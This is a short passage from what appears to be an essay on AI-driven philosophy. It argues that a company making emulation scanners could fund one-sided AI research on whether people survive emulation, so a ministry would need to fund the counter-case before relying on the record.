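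The quality of such a record would depend on who funded it. In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) expects philosophy to become capital-intensive, with AI systems driving a significant share of research. The company that makes the scanner could then pay for ten thousand hours of AI work answering objections to the view that people survive emulation, while nobody paid to develop those objections. Before relying on the record, the ministry would need to spend a similar amount on developing the case that emulation kills.
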